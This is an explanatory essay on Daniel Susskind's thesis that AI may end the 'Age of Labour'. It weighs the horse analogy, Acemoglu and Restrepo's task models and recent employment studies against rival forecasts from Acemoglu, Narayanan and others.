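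Horses also benefited from a complementing force. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how canals made it much cheaper to move goods by horse-drawn barge, and people moved far more goods. In 1831 the owner of a coach service predicted "annihilation" by the railways. He was right about coaches on routes that competed directly with trains, but total demand for horses at first held steady or grew. For most of the nineteenth century, anyone who feared for the horse's future would have seemed as wrong as Susskind thinks the Luddites were about mass unemployment.

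In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike the horses that once pulled loads, can move to new and more complex tasks. A clerk who is made redundant, for example, may learn an occupation that didn't exist when she left school.

The formal model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2017) has two kinds of innovation. Automation transfers existing tasks to machines, and other innovations create new tasks at which people have the comparative advantage. They begin with a version in which the amount of machinery and the state of technology are fixed. In that version, automation reduces employment and labour's share of income, and may reduce wages, while new tasks do the opposite.

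The full model lets firms choose which kind of innovation to pursue. When machines displace people, labour becomes cheaper relative to what it can produce, which weakens the incentive to automate further and makes it more profitable to invent tasks for people. The two kinds of innovation can then keep pace with each other, and labour keeps a role in the economy. But in the published version, *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) find that if hiring machinery is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, firms eventually automate every task. The model also allows what they call a "horse equilibrium", in which technological progress impoverishes workers. In a research brief for MIT, also titled *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say there is "no guarantee" that the incentive to create new tasks is powerful enough.

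Susskind asks why the same incentive did nothing for horses. They also became cheaper when tractors and lorries displaced them, which should have given inventors a reason to devise new tasks for them. But no fall in their price could create nearly as much work as they had done before, because machines had overtaken them at nearly everything useful they could do. Becoming cheaper helps only workers who can still do things that machines can't do, or can do only at greater cost.

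This is a good reply to the model, which takes for granted that people will have the comparative advantage in new tasks. That is a form of the superiority assumption, and stating it mathematically doesn't make it safer to rely on. The reply is less decisive when applied to people today. Susskind concedes that people are still so far ahead of machines in many respects that inventing new tasks for them remains a reasonable hope. He objects to relying on that hope as people come to resemble horses in more and more kinds of work.

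People also differ from horses in that they own the machines, and *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that they will spend the resulting wealth on human pursuits. They may also prefer to pay people rather than machines for some things. Chess is more popular than it was before a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because spectators want to watch people play. But horses also kept a role in leisure, which supports far fewer of them than farming and transport once did. Ownership would protect only people who have a share in the machines or can persuade the owners to hire them.

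Acemoglu and Restrepo have themselves become more worried. Susskind notes that in later work they warn of "excessive automation" and call on governments to use taxes and regulation to encourage technologies that complement people.

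## Why might the Age of Labour end, and is it ending?

Economists once thought they could predict which tasks machines would be unable to take over. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers could do "routine" tasks, meaning those with rules a person could state fully enough to program, but would struggle with everything else. Their examples of non-routine work included medical diagnosis, legal writing, driving a truck, and forming and testing hypotheses. If they had been right, people would have kept many tasks that no machine could do, and the Age of Labour would have been fairly safe.

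### How machines got past routine work

The supposed limit reflected how programmers automated tasks in the 1980s. To build an "expert system", they asked an expert how she did her job and turned her answers into instructions. But people can't explain much of what they know. A dermatologist may recognise a dangerous mole at a glance without being able to say exactly how, so she can't give a programmer complete rules for doing so.

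Learning systems don't need an expert to explain how she does a task. Susskind's example is a program that Stanford researchers described in 2017. It found patterns in 129,450 past cases, and could then tell from a photograph whether a mark on the skin was cancerous as accurately as 21 leading dermatologists. Some of its creators later worried that it had partly learned to detect rulers, because doctors are more likely to measure moles that look suspicious. Susskind replies that it still appeared to beat doctors on new photographs, but that does little to answer the worry if those photographs had rulers in them too.

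Later systems provide clearer evidence. In 2021 Susskind accepted that no driverless car could yet manage without some human attention, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The result is on the reading list for Susskind's 2026 Gresham lecture *Education*. Forming and testing hypotheses is a large part of mathematicians' work, so that task no longer belongs on a list of things computers can't do.

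Susskind thinks any new list of safe tasks would soon go out of date as well. He prefers to assume only that machines will do more in future than they do now, which is the idea behind task encroachment. Several recent economic models take a similar approach. They arrange all the tasks in the economy in a line, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Machines do everything up to some point on the line, and people do the rest. Technological progress moves that point towards the harder tasks, and the economist doesn't have to know in advance which tasks come next.

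When the point moves, people lose the tasks it has passed. Susskind complains that economists have studied this effect but mostly ignored a second one, that fewer tasks are left at which machines can make people more useful. Encroachment therefore strengthens the substituting force and, other things being equal, weakens the complementing force.

Other things may not be equal. Suppose software takes over nine-tenths of the work in a legal case. Clients must then bring ten times as many cases to keep lawyers as busy as before. If cheaper advice leads them to bring twelve times as many, lawyers will be busier. But if software then takes over half of the remaining work, clients must bring twenty times as many cases as they did originally to keep lawyers as busy as they were at the start. As software takes over more tasks, it gets harder for demand to make up for the lost work, though the theory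 doesn't predict when it will fail to.

### Three mismatches, and then perhaps too little work

Susskind expects frictional technological unemployment to come first, when there is still enough work for everyone but some people cannot take it up. One cause is that workers lack the skills that the available jobs require. Governments in the twentieth century responded to new technology with more schooling and later more university places, and Bill Clinton said in 1996 that he wanted two years of college to become as universal as high school. Susskind still considers education the best response available, but he doubts that schools can identify "future-proof" skills, because nobody knows which ones AI will leave to people. In his February 2026 lecture, he says that skills mismatches are growing and becoming harder to solve.

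Workers may also live in the wrong place. The pandemic showed how closely some jobs depend on location. In one American survey, 71 per cent of people earning more than $180,000 could work remotely, compared with 41 per cent of those earning less than $24,000. Identity can be a barrier too, as some men who have lost factory jobs are reluctant to take work done mostly by women. Susskind points out that this work includes many of the jobs that are hardest to automate. Women make up 92.2 per cent of American nurses and 82.5 per cent of social workers.

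Murnane, one of the economists behind the routine-task hypothesis, lists recent changes that show how the mismatches could combine. He says AI has reduced demand for people in customer service, data entry and bookkeeping, and increased it in engineering, data science, construction, and heating and cooling. To benefit, a bookkeeper might have to learn a building trade, move to wherever firms are building, and come to see herself as a manual worker. Even if the total number of jobs held steady, that might not help her much.

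If encroachment goes far enough, the problem becomes structural, and retraining the bookkeeper no longer helps. Susskind has changed what he says about how likely this is more than about when it might begin. In his 2020 book he cited a survey in which computer scientists gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. He found that hard to believe, and expected some tasks to remain for people even in 2100. But he thought work could run short before machines did everything, and he still expected this to happen this century.

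In April 2026 Susskind noted that the leaders of the large technology companies now promise AI that beats people at every economically useful task within five to ten years. He called "that scenario" possible but not inevitable. It isn't clear whether he meant the leaders' prediction or only a shortage of work. If he meant the prediction, he now takes seriously something he used to doubt would happen by the end of the century.

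Susskind's forecast for the next few years has hardly changed. In 2020 he expected frictional unemployment to be the main problem for about a decade, and in February and May 2026 he still expected this for now and in the medium term. This is a little surprising, given how much AI improved in between. One explanation is that he doesn't expect firms to adopt inventions quickly. In a 2025 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, he notes that the machines of the 1780s took many decades to affect Britain's productivity statistics. He also expects AI to affect the pay and quality of jobs before it affects their number, much as the Luddites complained about bad work as well as lost work.

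In his September 2026 book, *What Should My Children Do?*, Susskind gives more attention to what work would be left for people if AI became generally as capable as they are. Camilla Cavendish's *Financial Times* review, excerpted on Penguin Random House's page for the book, says he thinks people will still prefer to watch human athletes, trust human judges with moral decisions and value human empathy in healthcare and teaching. Susskind had mentioned such preferences before, as one of several reasons why some tasks would stay with people. They matter much more in the new book's scenario, because if machines can do everything cheaply, there is no technical or financial reason to employ a person.

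It is uncertain whether that would keep enough people in work. Professional sport employs very few people compared with the millions in nursing, teaching and care. People who lose their jobs may also want a human nurse but be unable to afford one. Susskind argued in 2021 that no economic law guarantees enough demand for the tasks left to people.

He also disputes Acemoglu's view that AI will make "soft skills", such as communication and teamwork, more important. Murnane finds this part of the book less convincing, and cites research by Ben Weidmann and David Deming showing that these skills have remained valuable. But he also says that AI companions have become impressive at imitating empathy. A machine may be good enough for customers who only want to feel listened to, and a person keeps the advantage only with customers who care who or what is listening.

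### What has happened to employment so far

Acemoglu and Restrepo provide some of the best evidence that the substituting force can outweigh the complementing force. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they compared American local labour markets whose industries adopted many industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 with those whose industries adopted few. A local boom or slump might change how many robots firms bought, so they used robot adoption by the same industries in Europe to isolate the effect of better technology. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. If about 60 per cent of adults have jobs, that is roughly three jobs lost per robot.

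This is a serious problem for the view that new machines always create as many jobs as they destroy. But American firms added only about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total loss was small, and national employment kept growing for other reasons. The result also may not hold in other countries. In Germany, which has used robots much more heavily, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that new service jobs fully offset the losses in manufacturing. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the burden, while many existing workers stayed with their employers and took on new tasks.

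AI may also be affecting young people first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering millions of American workers from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to July 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work and were less apparent where they used it as an aid.

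Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for anything that affected all the workers at a firm equally, so the result doesn't simply reflect exposed firms having a bad few years. It is harder to rule out causes that affected juniors in particular, such as employers hiring too many of them during the pandemic and then stopping. But the pattern persisted when they left out technology firms, which makes over-hiring a less likely explanation.

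In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved only about 3 per cent of their time. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly asked chatbots for help with single tasks, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long pieces of work with little supervision.

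More recent assessments still find no general collapse. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though AI would probably affect entry-level jobs (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). In July, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, also saw no significant impact on the American labour market. McCrory works for a company that sells AI and might prefer the public not to blame AI for unemployment, but he was contradicting his own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned of heavy losses of office jobs.

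Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. That is a good reason not to count every automated task as a lost job, but there could still be fewer openings for people looking for work. If AI does half the tasks of ten accountants, and the firm has no more accounts to prepare than before, it may need only five accountants, even though accountancy still exists as an occupation.

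The Age of Labour therefore doesn't seem to be ending yet, at least in the countries with good data. But firms may wait for a recession before they cut staff. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that 88 per cent of middle-skill job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession. If AI follows the same pattern, a few years of stable employment figures could understate how many jobs it has put at risk.

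### Is Susskind wrong about the direction or only the timing?

Acemoglu's forecasts are much more cautious than the technology companies'. In July 2026 he expected little full automation within ten years. He had set out his reasoning in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy, and that firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of all work. Both estimates came from research on far weaker AI than today's, so 4.6 per cent is probably too low now.

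In an October 2026 exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu also accepts that current models have impressive capabilities but thinks AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. He objects to treating goal-driven, autonomous behaviour as intelligence, since plants and insects show it too. If he is right, the AI that technology leaders promise, which would beat people at everything, may be a long way off.

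This is largely compatible with Susskind's view. He also expects enough work in the medium term, and a shortage could still arrive later in the century even if Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is exactly right. Acemoglu's worry about "excessive automation" suggests that he sees the same danger, though he has more faith in governments to prevent it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disagrees with Susskind more deeply. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI to electricity, because after discovering its principles people still had to develop useful products and change how they worked. This part of his argument is about timing, and Susskind's own example of the 1780s supports it. It applies less well to some kinds of work, such as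 programming. Susskind's interviewer at the Future of Life Institute pointed out that programmers can use a new coding system almost as soon as it exists.

But Narayanan also believes that AI will greatly amplify what people can do, and that jobs will change radically as a result. He advises people to build skills that complement AI, because anyone who assumes their skills will soon be worthless may miss the best time in history to develop them. Unlike Susskind, he expects the complementing force to stay strong. He allows for an exception if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, though he isn't very worried about that. His advice may be sensible for an individual even if Susskind is right, because skills that complement AI could pay well for many years before machines overtake them. But this doesn't show that there will be enough such work for everyone.

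AI's effect on workers might also depend on how far companies design it to enhance people's skills instead of replacing them, as Autor and James Manyika argue in an article that Murnane cites. Susskind has some sympathy with this view. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says that in every year since 1981 the American tax system has taxed employing a person more heavily than using a machine, and that a government could change that. But he doubts that steering technology towards helping workers will solve the problem, because even its inventors often can't tell in advance whether it will help workers or replace them. The same invention can also help workers at first and replace them later. For example, a satnav helps drivers find their way, but helps replace them when cars can drive themselves.

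He also questions the aim. If society could find other ways to share out income, and people could find purpose outside their jobs, it might be better to let machines take the work. This is a reason to welcome the end of the Age of Labour, but it doesn't make that end less likely.

*A brave new workless world* (2020), a strategy+business review of Susskind's 2020 book, argues that he leaves out the shrinking working-age populations of much of North America, Europe and Asia. If the number of people who want jobs fell by a fifth, the demand for human work could also fall by a fifth without adding to unemployment. Even if machines reduce the demand for labour, a shrinking workforce could delay or even prevent the resulting unemployment.

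The effect could be smaller than it sounds, because a shortage of workers raises wages and gives firms more reason to automate. The review notes that immigration and the cost of foreign labour will also affect how fast firms automate. Countries such as Nigeria will get no protection from a shrinking workforce, because their working-age populations are growing quickly and many more young people will soon be looking for their first job.
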